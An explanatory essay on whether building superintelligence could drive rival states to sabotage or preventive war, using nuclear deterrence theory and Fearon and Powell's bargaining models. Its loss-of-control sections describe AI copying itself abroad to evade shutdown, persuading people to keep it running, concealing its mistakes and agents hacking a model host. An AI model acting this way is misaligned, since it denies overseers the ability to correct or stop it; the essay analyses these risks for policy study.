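# Superintelligence and state survival: could advanced AI push rival powers into preventive attack?

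## The basic concepts and where the argument came from

Superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, does not yet exist. Some strategists argue that a state trying to build it would endanger its rivals whether it lost control of the system or kept it, and that those rivals would feel pressure to sabotage or attack the project before it succeeded. The argument draws on the theory of nuclear deterrence, which political scientists worked out during the Cold War, and on a much smaller literature about what might happen once machines can improve themselves.

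### Rival states and nuclear deterrence

No authority above states can enforce their promises or rescue them from attack. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning the absence of a ruler rather than chaos. A government therefore has to consider what its rivals could do as well as what they say they intend, since an election or a coup can change intentions. It also has to judge its strength relative to theirs, because doubling its army adds little safety if the country next door triples its own.

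*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a critique of the case for racing to superintelligence, starts from defensive realism, a theory in which states put their own survival first and act mainly to prevent threats to it. Even states that don't want conquest can frighten each other into an arms race. In this security dilemma, one state takes a step to protect itself, which makes the other less safe. The other responds, and the first takes the response as proof of hostility.

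In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom recounts that at the 1986 Reykjavík summit, Ronald Reagan offered to share the technology of his planned missile shield with the Soviet Union. Reagan may well have been sincere, but Mikhail Gorbachev thought the offer was a ruse. He pointed out that the Americans would not even share their milking machines.

A shield can alarm other states because of how nuclear deterrence works. A state deters an attack by making the attacker expect to lose more than it could gain, and with nuclear weapons the threatened loss is enormous. But the threat works only if the victim can still carry it out after being hit. So nuclear powers put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers, where an enemy will struggle to find them all. A state whose forces can survive a first strike and retaliate has a second-strike capability.

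Suppose a country owns 400 warheads and a surprise attack destroys 95% of them. The remaining 20 could still wreck many cities, and hardly any political gain is worth that. When two states can each inflict this damage on the other, no matter who strikes first, they are in a condition of mutual assured destruction. The weaker side doesn't need to be able to win a war to deter the stronger one. Katzke and Futerman observe that the United States might win an all-out war with China and still be unwilling to lose a single major city. The United States and the Soviet Union applied the same idea in a 1990 joint statement, which aimed to remove the incentive for a first strike by giving priority to forces that could survive one.

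If 20 of a state's warheads would survive a first strike, but its rival has a missile shield that can stop 18 of them, the rival might start to think it could bear the retaliation. Knowing this, the state would have reason to panic before anyone had fired. A machine that could find hidden submarines would have the same effect by reducing the number of warheads that survive. Much of the worry about superintelligence is that it could reduce the number of warheads able to get through in retaliation, though whether any AI could do this is disputed.

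### What the AI terms mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds humans at most cognitive tasks. A firm could use one such system as both its accountant and its patent lawyer. Superintelligence would be much more capable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that it might be as far ahead of us as we are of frogs or fieldmice. The best human chess player has no hope against a good chess program, and a superintelligence would have the same advantage over us in weapons design, hacking and negotiation too.

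Writers on strategy do not all use the word this way, so two experts can agree about every technical fact and still disagree about whether superintelligence is near. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney means a system that exceeds human capabilities in every strategically important domain, so one that wrote bad poetry could qualify. Mazarr sets a still lower bar in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the RAND Corporation. He counts a system that performs thousands of functions as well as humans and some of them dramatically better, which is close to what other people call AGI.

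Intelligence recursion is AI research and development done by AI systems on their own. A laboratory would have a model design its successor, which would design the next one, while the human staff mostly watched. The older term for a runaway version of this process is "intelligence explosion."

In Bostrom's model of the process, a system's intelligence, I, grows at a rate equal to the effort going into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Suppose the difficulty is a constant, k, and the system supplies all the effort itself, in proportion to its intelligence. Then dI/dt = I/k, and intelligence grows exponentially.

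In Bostrom's second, more dramatic case, the difficulty of improving the system falls as its intelligence, I, rises, in proportion to 1/I. While humans alone supply a constant effort, c, growth follows dI/dt = cI, and Bostrom picks a value of c that makes intelligence double every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. Measured from the point when the system's contribution equals the humans', the next doubling takes 7.5 months. Intelligence reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when the equation's solution becomes infinite.

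Bostrom offers this only as an illustration, and he notes that physical limits would interfere before any infinity. The result depends almost entirely on the assumption about difficulty. If improvement instead gets harder in proportion to I, the same self-improving system gives dI/dt = 1/k, so growth is linear and there is no explosion. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth. Rendall and colleagues, who take the explosion seriously, name David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2025) as possibly one of the strongest arguments against it. They also report the more practical objection that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and factories before they change anything.

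Loss of control means that a state or company can no longer direct, correct or stop its own AI system. For example, operators might order a shutdown and then find that copies of the system are running on servers in other countries. Rendall and colleagues describe this possibility and a less technical one, in which the system persuades people to leave it switched on. Neither requires the system to be conscious or hostile, because continued operation helps with almost any goal that training might have produced. A government that orders its AI to attack another country has not lost control in this sense.

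An actor has a decisive strategic advantage, by Bostrom's standard definition, when its advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". He draws a rough parallel with the period after 1945, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. He thinks the Americans may have had such an advantage, or been in a position to get it, before the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

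Not everyone accepts the example. In Katja Grace's 2014 online reading group on the book, one participant argued that bombing Soviet cities in the first year could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered after losing a huge amount of territory and most of its manufacturing to Germany in 1941–42. He thought that destroying a few more cities would not have crippled it and might have led its army to advance across the rest of Europe. The second view seems stronger for 1945, when the United States had few bombs and had to deliver them by aeroplane. A monopoly on a terrible weapon gives its owner a decisive advantage only if the owner has enough of the weapons and can get them to their targets.

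### Preemptive and preventive attack

A preemptive attack is a first strike by a state that believes an enemy attack is imminent. A preventive attack is a strike by a state that acts now because it expects its rival to be stronger later. The usual example of preemption is Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in 1967, when Egyptian forces were massed near the border. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor that was not yet running was a preventive attack.

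If war is coming tomorrow anyway, a government loses little more by striking today and may prevent a great deal of harm. A government considering a preventive strike is at peace today and could still be at peace next year. It would be accepting all the losses of a war to avert a danger that may never arrive. The case for striking anyway rests on the fear that a rising state will use its future strength, because it cannot credibly promise not to.

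Most of the AI literature uses "preemptive" to mean "preventive". Katzke and Futerman call an attack on American data centres and chip factories preemptive because it would come before the superintelligence exists, but that timing makes it preventive by definition. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* likewise uses "pre-emptive military strike" for a Chinese attack meant to stop the United States from acquiring a decisive AI. Mazarr is more careful and writes of preventive war.

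The slip makes such an attack sound like self-defence against an advancing army, when the target is a research project. An awkward middle case arises if a rival's AI is visibly undergoing an intelligence recursion, because the shift in power might then be weeks away. "Preventive" would still be the right word, since the threat would be a shift in power and not an attack, but the government would have about as little time to decide as one facing an invasion.

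### From Turing to the national security debate

The idea that machines might overtake humans is nearly as old as the computer. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that once machines could think, they would probably soon surpass human abilities, and that we should expect them to take control eventually. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, described how machines could surpass us. A machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, so it could build a superior successor, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Both men said little about war between states in this context.

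Soldiers had begun to discuss preventing advanced AI by 2010. *International cooperation vs. AI arms race*, an online essay, quotes a footnote in which the philosopher David Chalmers describes discussing with cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the American military would try to prevent the creation of advanced AI, given the risks. The consensus was that it would not, since holding back would only make it more likely that a foreign power got there first. That reasoning leads easily to the question of whether the military would try to stop the foreign power's project.

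Shulman (2011) explicitly compared AI with nuclear weapons. He argued that in an intelligence explosion a small difference in research progress could turn into a massive military disparity, and that the risk of a catastrophic accident during development was also high. States would therefore gain more from controlling AI than they had from nuclear treaties, but control would be harder because cheating would be more difficult to detect and punish.

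Bostrom's book gave the idea the form that later writers inherited. He first asked how far ahead a leading project is likely to be. He examined six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb, the first satellite and the intercontinental missile, and found that the runner-up trailed by between one month and five years. A lead like that hardly matters if AI takes decades to go from human level to superintelligence, but if it takes weeks, rivals cannot catch a project that is even one month ahead.

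In the in-between case, both projects are climbing at the same time, but the race may be less close than it looks. Suppose the climb takes a year and the leader starts six months ahead. If a system takes nine months to reach the point where it does most of the work of improving itself, and three more to reach superintelligence, the leader finishes in month 12, and the follower reaches the self-improving phase in month 15.

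Bostrom wrote that in a winner-takes-all race between two nations, the one falling behind might be tempted to launch a desperate strike rather than await defeat. The front-runner, expecting this, might be tempted to strike first. Bostrom called the front-runner's strike preemptive, which is the correct term because it would answer an attack the front-runner expects. Elsewhere in the book he wrote that a powerful state unable to acquire a foreign project might destroy it, especially if the host country has no effective deterrent. But he added that a surgical strike might set off a larger war, and might fail if the host had taken precautions. In 2014 he also saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking very hard for such projects, and he thought they might miss an intelligence explosion entirely.

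For a decade, mostly philosophers and AI researchers discussed this argument. Then in June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, published a widely read series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. In one of them, *The Free World Must Prevail*, he claimed that superintelligence would leave older militaries hopelessly outclassed within years, and that the advantage would probably be decisive even against nuclear deterrents. He wanted the United States and its allies to build it first. That November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project.

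Katzke and Futerman replied in December by granting the premise that superintelligence would break nuclear deterrence. In that case, they argued, China and Russia have strong reasons to see an American project as a threat to their existence and to consider attacking it. The advantage that is supposed to justify racing also gives rivals a reason to stop the race by force. This is a good argument against those who favor racing, but it leaves open whether the premise is true.

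In 2025 AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Delaney reads them as forecasting that great powers would forcibly stop one another from racing to superintelligence, through cyberattacks on data centres or even physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. The three hoped that the expectation of sabotage would deter the race, and they called this regime Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Mazarr also thought that stability between the United States and China was becoming a real concern, but he proposed mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats.

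### Where AI stands in late 2026

Rendall and colleagues stress that superintelligence is still a theoretical possibility, and they expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction for that reason. But it now looks closer than it did when Bostrom wrote. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined estimate was a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans at nearly all tasks by 2047. Forecasts for AGI have since moved closer, and many people now expect it within a decade, while a few say it is already here. AI coding agents do so much of the engineering in AI development that Rendall and colleagues think the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle are arguably visible. Controlling AI has also become a practical problem. In August 2026 OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, each published a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging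 Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests of AI capability are imprecise and often wrong, so two governments assessing the same rival project could reach quite different views of how close it is to superintelligence.

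## The argument that a rival's superintelligence is a threat whether or not it is controlled

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a state would have reason to fear a rival's superintelligence even if the rival failed to control it. By contrast, a government usually fears a rival's weapons programme because it might work, and is relieved if it fails, for example if a missile explodes on the launch pad.

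### The argument step by step

Hendrycks and colleagues make the argument in a few sentences. Spelled out, it goes like this:

1. A state may build superintelligence.
2. That state will then either lose control of the system or keep control of it.
3. If it loses control, the survival of every state is at risk.
4. If it keeps control, the survival of its rivals is at risk.
5. States act to protect their survival.
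6. So the rivals will try to stop the project before it succeeds.

Steps 1 to 4 are mostly about technology, and steps 5 and 6 are about what governments choose to do. Step 4 is also partly about politics, because a powerful AI endangers other countries only if its owner might use it against them.

The argument has a gap because none of its steps covers what governments believe. If Chinese intelligence concludes that a huge American data centre is training a better customer-service bot, Beijing will leave it alone, even if the data centre is actually running an intelligence recursion. If the analysts make the opposite mistake, Beijing might attack a data centre that is only training a customer-service bot. So the conclusion follows only if the rivals come to believe steps 1 to 4 in time to act.

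The rivals also have to think that they can stop the project and that doing so is safer than waiting. If a government that cares only about survival sees a 10% chance that a rival's project will end its independence, and a 30% chance that attacking the project will bring nuclear retaliation, it would wait. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to prefer sabotage to open attack, which should lower the risk of retaliation.

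### What a state could do with an AI it controlled

In step 4, Hendrycks and colleagues say that a rival that keeps control of its AI is a threat to survival if "the AI is powerful". They describe two levels of power. A state with subnuclear dominance could cripple its rivals' infrastructure or defeat their conventional forces, but those rivals could still retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state with a strategic monopoly could reshape world affairs on its own terms, and its rivals might no longer be able to retaliate.

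If China had subnuclear dominance, it might be able to black out Texas and sink any American fleet that came near Taiwan. The United States would lose a great deal of influence and perhaps a war in Asia. But China still couldn't occupy the United States or install a new government there, because America would still have its nuclear warheads. Only a strategic monopoly clearly threatens the survival of a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman likewise say that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage only if it undermines the threat of nuclear retaliation, and only if it arrives as a very fast jump in capability, since otherwise other states could keep up.

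Aschenbrenner illustrates the power of a technological lead with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and an American-led coalition with a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war. The war killed 292 coalition troops and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the example shows at most that such a lead could bring dominance in a war fought without them. His separate argument that superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power depends on weapons that nobody has built.

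In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more modest claim, that even someone who doubts superintelligence could destroy humanity should see it as an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it. This is easier to defend, because a state can lose its power more easily than its existence, but it also justifies less risk. A government might well risk nuclear war to stay independent, but risking one to remain a superpower would be harder to explain to its people.

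### Loss of control and "better dead than Red"

Step 3 needs less argument, at least if the AI that escapes control could defeat every army. Katzke and Futerman quote the political scientist Nathan Sears, who points out that no state can survive unless humanity does. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive advantage could replace international anarchy with a hierarchy that it ran, but if the superintelligence escaped, the AI might run the hierarchy instead.

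Hendrycks and colleagues fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit chance of losing control of the technology, despite the danger to their own populations, rather than fall behind. They compare this reasoning to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which meant that losing to the communists would be worse than risking nuclear war.

Officials could decide to build superintelligence without being especially reckless, as Katzke and Futerman show with an example. Suppose American leaders think there is a 10% chance they will lose control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they hold back. If they consider Chinese domination as bad as a loss of control, they will choose to build, because by their estimates building would halve the chance of the worst outcome.

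Chinese leaders with the same beliefs about the United States would build too. If each project has an independent 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is 19%. Both governments would have built to avoid a 20% risk and ended up with one almost as large, before counting the chance that the other side wins.

The physicist Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the Manhattan Project, faced a similar choice when his colleagues worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. If they stopped, Germany might get the bomb first. Compton would not have gone ahead if the risk had been higher than three in a million. Katzke and Futerman quote him as saying it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. A 10% risk is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit.

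The comparison is a little unfair to modern officials. Compton's colleagues could calculate from known physics whether the atmosphere would burn, but nobody can do the equivalent calculation for loss of control. A government that applied his limit to superintelligence would in effect ban it, because no developer could show that a project met the limit.

The gamble looks even worse to countries outside the project. Brazil would face the same 10% chance of disaster but would get none of the power if the gamble succeeded. A Brazilian official could want the project stopped without believing that superintelligence would give anyone a decisive advantage. This seems to be the most persuasive part of the argument, though Brazil is in a poor position to stop anybody.

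"Better dead than Red" could also lead to an attack. Someone who would rather risk nuclear war than live under a rival has as much reason to bomb the rival's AI as to gamble on controlling his own.

### Are there other possible outcomes?

A state can have partial control of its AI, so step 2 isn't the truism it appears to be. An army's AI might follow every order to design missiles while concealing its own mistakes. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over one decision after another until they can no longer take them back. Halfway through, the AI might be too unreliable to use for conquest but not capable enough to escape.

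Katzke and Futerman argue that if AI improves slowly, other states can run their own projects and stay roughly level, as countries did with the technologies of the Industrial Revolution. They accept that a leader could still pull away gradually, but they think this is less likely because rivals would see it coming and could steal the technology or attack. Slow progress therefore makes a strategic monopoly harder to get but gives worried rivals more time to attack.

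Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that a state could keep control of its AI and never reach superintelligence. Its rivals would then have much less to fear, and if they had attacked early, they would have fought a war to prevent a superintelligence that would never have been built anyway.

If the United States and China reached superintelligence within weeks of each other, neither would have a monopoly, but that might not be safe either. Aschenbrenner thinks a close race is the most dangerous kind, because new weapons would keep upsetting deterrence and neither side would dare to slow down. But the threat here comes from an unstable balance of power, and stopping one of the projects could make it worse. If the United States destroyed China's system and kept its own, it would create the monopoly that rivals fear.

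Finally, states might share the technology. Hendrycks and colleagues end up favouring supervised development with shared benefits. If China had inspectors inside an American project and a guaranteed share of what it produced, American control would be much less alarming. But the guarantee would have to hold even after the United States no longer needed Chinese cooperation.

If we count all these cases as ways of keeping or losing control, step 2 holds, but step 4 is false for some of them, because a state can keep control of its AI without being able to threaten anyone's survival. The argument works best if a single state gets far ahead very quickly.

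### Capability without hostile intent

Being able to destroy a country does not make someone a threat to it unless there is some chance they would want to. Ireland, for example, is not planning to sabotage Britain's missile submarines, even though the missiles on one of them could destroy Dublin.

A strategic monopoly on superintelligence, unlike a submarine, might give its owner a permanent advantage. If Ireland turned out to be wrong about Britain, it could look for allies and rearm, but a country that was wrong about the owner of a superintelligence might never get the chance. Even a rival that completely trusts the owner's present government might therefore fear a later one. If the owner had a 2% chance each year of getting a government that would use the AI to dominate others, the chance of this happening at least once in 30 years would be about 45%.

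Neither superpower trusts the other that much. Katzke and Futerman point out that American advocates of racing have been open about their hopes. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", leading to an "eternal 1991". The Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, and a Chinese official could easily read the phrase as a threat to the government in Beijing. Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know what the Chinese government intends, but he thinks its record of repression is reason enough not to take the chance.

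Rendall and colleagues mention that AGI could help countries make binding commitments, which would address the underlying problem. But a rival would have to let someone build the AGI before finding out whether it helped.

So step 4 is too strong as a general claim, but it is plausible for states that already distrust each other. An American strategic monopoly would leave Japan and China equally helpless, yet hardly anyone expects Japan to bomb an American data centre.

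### Do the two dangers call for the same response?

Hendrycks and colleagues would use the same threat of sabotage against both dangers. They are right that if a rival's project never finishes, its AI can't escape control and the rival can't use it to dominate anyone. But for any response short of stopping the project, it matters a lot which danger a government is worried about.

No government wants to lose control of its own AI. If Chinese scientists found a flaw that would let an American system escape, the Americans would want to know, and China would have good reason to tell them. Rendall and colleagues therefore argue that all states should share methods for keeping AI aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intend. They cite a Cold War precedent in which the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorised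 use of nuclear weapons.

If the worry is domination, however, sharing safety research looks like a bad idea, because it helps the rival build an AI that it can use. Suppose a rival is certain to build superintelligence, has a 30% chance of losing control of it, and will dominate everyone if it keeps control. Sharing safety research cuts the chance of losing control to 15%, but raises the chance of domination from 70% to 85%. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse extinction is than foreign rule. Compton would see it as a great improvement, while the leaders in Katzke and Futerman's example, who think the two outcomes are equally bad, would see no benefit.

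The physicist Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the fundamental danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not it escapes control, and that much alignment work speeds up progress towards dangerous capabilities. If he is right, a government that shares its safety research could help its rival build superintelligence sooner.

### Aschenbrenner's case for racing

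Aschenbrenner wants the United States to win the race partly because he thinks the risk of losing control makes a lead more valuable. Partway through an intelligence explosion, American developers might need to pause for six months to make sure their systems were safe. They could do so with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would be too afraid of China to stop. The Marine Corps University article *Strong Artificial Intelligence* likewise calls for the "Free World" to win the race, while accepting that existential risks remain for any winner.

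Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty "fanciful" because there would be too much to gain by cheating. When the superpowers cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that secretly built more would have gained very little. If both had disarmed completely, a secret crash programme could have given one of them an enormous advantage. He thinks an agreement to hold back on AI would be like complete disarmament, because a head start of a few months might be decisive.

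He proposes offering China a deal once the United States is clearly going to win. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. In return, China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology. He hopes the deal would also prevent a last-ditch attempt to sabotage Western projects.

China has no reason to accept the offer until the United States is clearly winning, but that is also when China has its strongest reason to attack and only an American promise to suggest that it could safely wait. Aschenbrenner himself expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous", at least initially, because states that are falling behind will have only a short time to disable the leader's computers.

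Rendall and colleagues object that he seems to assume the United States could reach superintelligence without provoking a preventive war, and could then intimidate the Chinese government into accepting American terms or overthrow it with acceptable losses. They add that an American monopoly could empower a dictator inside the United States, and that the Trump administration has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned. This last objection seriously weakens the plan, because a two-year lead makes the world safer only if the government that has it is willing to give up some of it.

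### Why a race might defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman accept Aschenbrenner's premise that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and assume that governments know this. The United States could then race without a serious risk of war only in a few circumstances, none of which helps the case for racing. China might not have noticed superintelligence's importance, but then there is no Chinese project to beat. The Americans might keep their own project secret, but it would be hard to hide the data centres, the power supply and the movements of the researchers. Or China might not attack because it expects to win, in which case the race is close and the United States lacks the comfortable lead that was supposed to give it time to work on safety.

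Better security doesn't solve the problem. If China can steal the results, it can keep up at little cost, and the United States has in effect paid for both programmes. If the United States moves everything to a few heavily guarded sites, theft becomes harder, so China would lose its less violent option, and a single attack could destroy much more. Katzke and Futerman think a rival might risk a limited strike, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons, hoping the United States would not start a nuclear war over it.

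They make a similar argument about loss of control, without taking a position on how likely it is overall. To give one state a decisive advantage, an AI would have to overpower every foreign army and every competing AI system. It would be most likely to do this if it improved extremely fast. But fast improvement also makes control harder, because methods that worked on the last version may fail on the next, and developers would have very little time to invent new ones. So anyone who says a superintelligence would be powerful enough to be worth racing for should also expect it to be unusually hard to control.

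A government that avoided both dangers would face another at home. Whoever ran the system, whether a company or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreigners. A project meant to defend democracy would therefore make a coup far more likely to succeed.

For these reasons, Katzke and Futerman describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does too. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is greater than 1/9, or about 11%. Because this threshold is low, they think an agreement could survive even with imperfect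 inspections.

But the result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. If officials put it at 12, because they think victory would make their country safe for good, racing gives the better result whatever the other side does. The trust dilemma then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race even though both would be better off if neither did. Aschenbrenner's hopes for an American victory suggest a number like 12. Katzke and Futerman base their lower number on the dangers of war, lost control and domestic tyranny, so a reader who thinks those dangers are small has no reason to accept it.

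### Would anyone actually start a preventive war?

Rendall and colleagues also oppose a race, but they are less sure that it would end in an attack. They think the United States would risk being overtaken by a rival, war breaking out, and humans losing control of the AI. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. Racing would also leave less time for safety research and make cooperation on it harder. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40% thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI, superintelligent or not, would emerge by 2043.

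Their worries about war go beyond deliberate attacks on AI projects. A race could encourage states to automate decisions about nuclear weapons, for which the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. It would also make the balance of power harder to judge, since AI systems are much harder to count than missiles. A state might enter a crisis confident of winning, unaware that its enemy had already hacked its forces.

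They give several reasons to doubt that a state would start a preventive war. Policymakers who think superintelligence is science fiction are unlikely to fight over it. Cyberattacks might not eliminate a rival's programme, and bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power, because the two leading AI countries are the United States and China. It is hard to imagine either country going to war with the other to stop something that appears harmless. From the outside, a data centre training a model to design drugs looks much like one training a model to design weapons.

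But Rendall and colleagues don't think these doubts settle the matter. The United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they suggest a state might do so again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. They think this would be especially likely if the rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion. They also suggest that an AI race could help turn a crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, into a war even if nobody had decided to attack an AI project.

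Some of these reasons for doubt would last longer than others. Attacking a nuclear power will still be terrifying in ten years, but policymakers may stop dismissing superintelligence as science fiction if AI keeps improving. Rendall and colleagues observe that disbelief may reduce the risk of preventive war while leading states to underestimate the risk of losing control. Persuading a government to take superintelligence seriously may therefore make it more careful with its own AI and also more willing to attack a rival's.

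## What formal models and strategy games show about the pressure to strike first

Political scientists modelled the choice between war and waiting long before many people worried about superintelligence. Their models show what a government would have to believe about a rival's AI before an attack seemed the better option, though they can't be used to predict how powerful an AI will be. More recent models apply the same methods to AI races, and several groups have had officials and researchers act out an AI crisis as a game.

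### Why states can usually do better than war

Because war kills soldiers and destroys cities, both sides would have been better off agreeing beforehand to whatever settlement ends it. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why sensible leaders sometimes fail to do this.

In Fearon's example, two states are bargaining over how to split $100. Either can go to war instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each side. Both would prefer any split that gives each side more than $30 and less than $70. Fearon calls these splits the bargaining range.

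More generally, suppose the prize is worth 1, state A wins a war with probability p, and the war costs A and B amounts a and b, respectively. War is worth p − a to A and 1 − p − b to B, so both prefer any deal that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. This range is a + b wide, which is the total cost of the war. War between two nuclear powers would be extremely costly, so there should be a wide range of deals that both prefer to fighting.

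An AI breakthrough still leaves a range of deals that both sides prefer to war. If it raised A's chance of winning from 50% to 80%, war would be worth $60 to A and nothing to B, and any split giving A between $60 and $100 would beat fighting. B would be much worse off, but once the breakthrough had happened, it would still do better to accept a bad deal than to start a war. So a rival's growing strength doesn't by itself explain an attack.

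Fearon assumes that leaders don't enjoy gambling for its own sake and that the states can divide the prize. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that better options than war exist even when the prize can't be divided. Survival may seem to be such a prize, since a government can't be partly overthrown. The two states could hold a lottery with the same odds as the war and avoid the losses from fighting, but the loser would refuse to hand over the prize.

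### Secrecy about AI

Fearon finds two convincing reasons why rational states fail to reach these bargains. States may hide or exaggerate their strength, or they may be unable to promise credibly to keep a deal.

Secrecy about AI could cause a war in the $100 example. Suppose the first state thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival has secretly built an AI that would give the rival an 80% chance of winning. A rival without the AI would accept $30, but a rival with it would demand $60. If the first state offers $60, it avoids war for certain and keeps $40. If it offers $30, it keeps $70 if the rival has no AI, but otherwise fights a war worth nothing to it. The low offer is worth $49 on average, more than the certain $40, so the first state makes it and accepts a 30% risk of war.

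A rival with the AI could say so, but a rival without it could make the same claim. Fearon proves that in a simple bargaining game of this kind, letting the states talk first does not change the risk of war. A demonstration would be more convincing, but it might show the other side what to steal or how to defend itself. Japan faced this problem before its 1904 war with Russia, when it could not have proved its strength without giving away some of its advantage.

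Sarah Kreps thinks uncertainty is the main danger with AI too. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers by six specialists, she argues that states are most likely to miscalculate during a long, uncertain period before AGI arrives. A faster and more transparent race might therefore be safer.

Powell gives a reason to doubt that reducing uncertainty prevents war. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted and made concessions in the hope of satisfying him. Once it became more certain of his aims, it concluded that it was unwilling to give him what he wanted, and it went to war. A government that learns the truth about a rival's AI might also decide to fight because of what it learns.

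### The commitment problem

The second obstacle, a commitment problem, can cause a war even if there are no secrets. A rival that expects to become much stronger would gladly promise to keep sharing the prize fairly, to avoid being attacked while it is still weak. Once it is stronger, the declining state will have less to threaten it with, and the rival will have a strong reason to demand more. *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that both states would prefer a guarantee to a war but know that the guarantee would be worthless.

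The rival could make concessions in advance, but it can concede at most everything now in dispute. If even that concession and the poor deal the declining state expects later are together worth less than fighting today, the declining state fights.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace terms it would later have to accept, and that it need not expect an invasion or think its rival is especially greedy. The pressure to strike therefore doesn't depend on a threat to survival. A Chinese government, for example, could be sure that the United States would never invade and still want to stop an American superintelligence, because once the United States had one, China might have to give way over Taiwan, trade and much else.

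In Powell's version of the model, war destroys a fraction d of the prize, and the rival's chance of winning is about to rise by Δ. If the states care nearly as much about the future as about the present, the declining state is sure to fight when

Δ(1 − d) > d.

If war would destroy 10% of the prize, a rise of just over 11 percentage points in the rival's chance of winning is enough to justify a preventive attack. If war would destroy 30%, the rise has to be about 43 points, and if it would destroy half or more, no rise is large enough. An all-out nuclear war would surely destroy more than half, so in this model a state should never start one to prevent a rival's breakthrough. A cyberattack that drew no retaliation might destroy almost nothing, so even a small shift in power could justify one.

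The speed of the shift in power matters as well as its size. Suppose war would destroy 10% of the prize and AI will eventually raise the rival's chance of winning by 40 percentage points. If this happens all at once, the declining state attacks. If it happens in ten steps of 4 points, each step is too small to make war unavoidable, because the rival can make a modest concession each time. This supports the view that an intelligence recursion lasting weeks would be far more dangerous than steady progress over decades, at least if diplomats need more than a few weeks to renegotiate.

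According to Fearon, one way for a rising state to avoid an attack is to give away some of its new strength. In Europe's old balance-of-power politics, a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals make gains too. The modern equivalent might be sharing chips or the AI model itself. This would help only if the chips or model were the source of the rising state's power and it couldn't take them back.

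### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how these parts fit together. Two states are competing for a prize worth 1 in each of ten periods. One of them, the declining state, has a 50% chance of winning a war now, but would have a 10% chance after its rival's AI breakthrough at the end of the first period. Whoever wins a war keeps the prize for all the remaining periods, and fighting reduces the declining state's total payoff by 0.1.

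War now is worth 10 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 4.9 to the declining state. If it waits, the most the rival can give it in the first period is the whole prize, which is worth 1. After the breakthrough, the rival need only offer what the declining state could expect from a war over the other nine periods, which is 9 × 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting is worth at most 1.8, so the declining state attacks.

If the two states shared the prize equally for all ten periods, each would get 5.0. If war also reduces the rival's payoff by 0.1, both would prefer sharing to fighting. The declining state attacks anyway, because the rival would stop sharing after the breakthrough.

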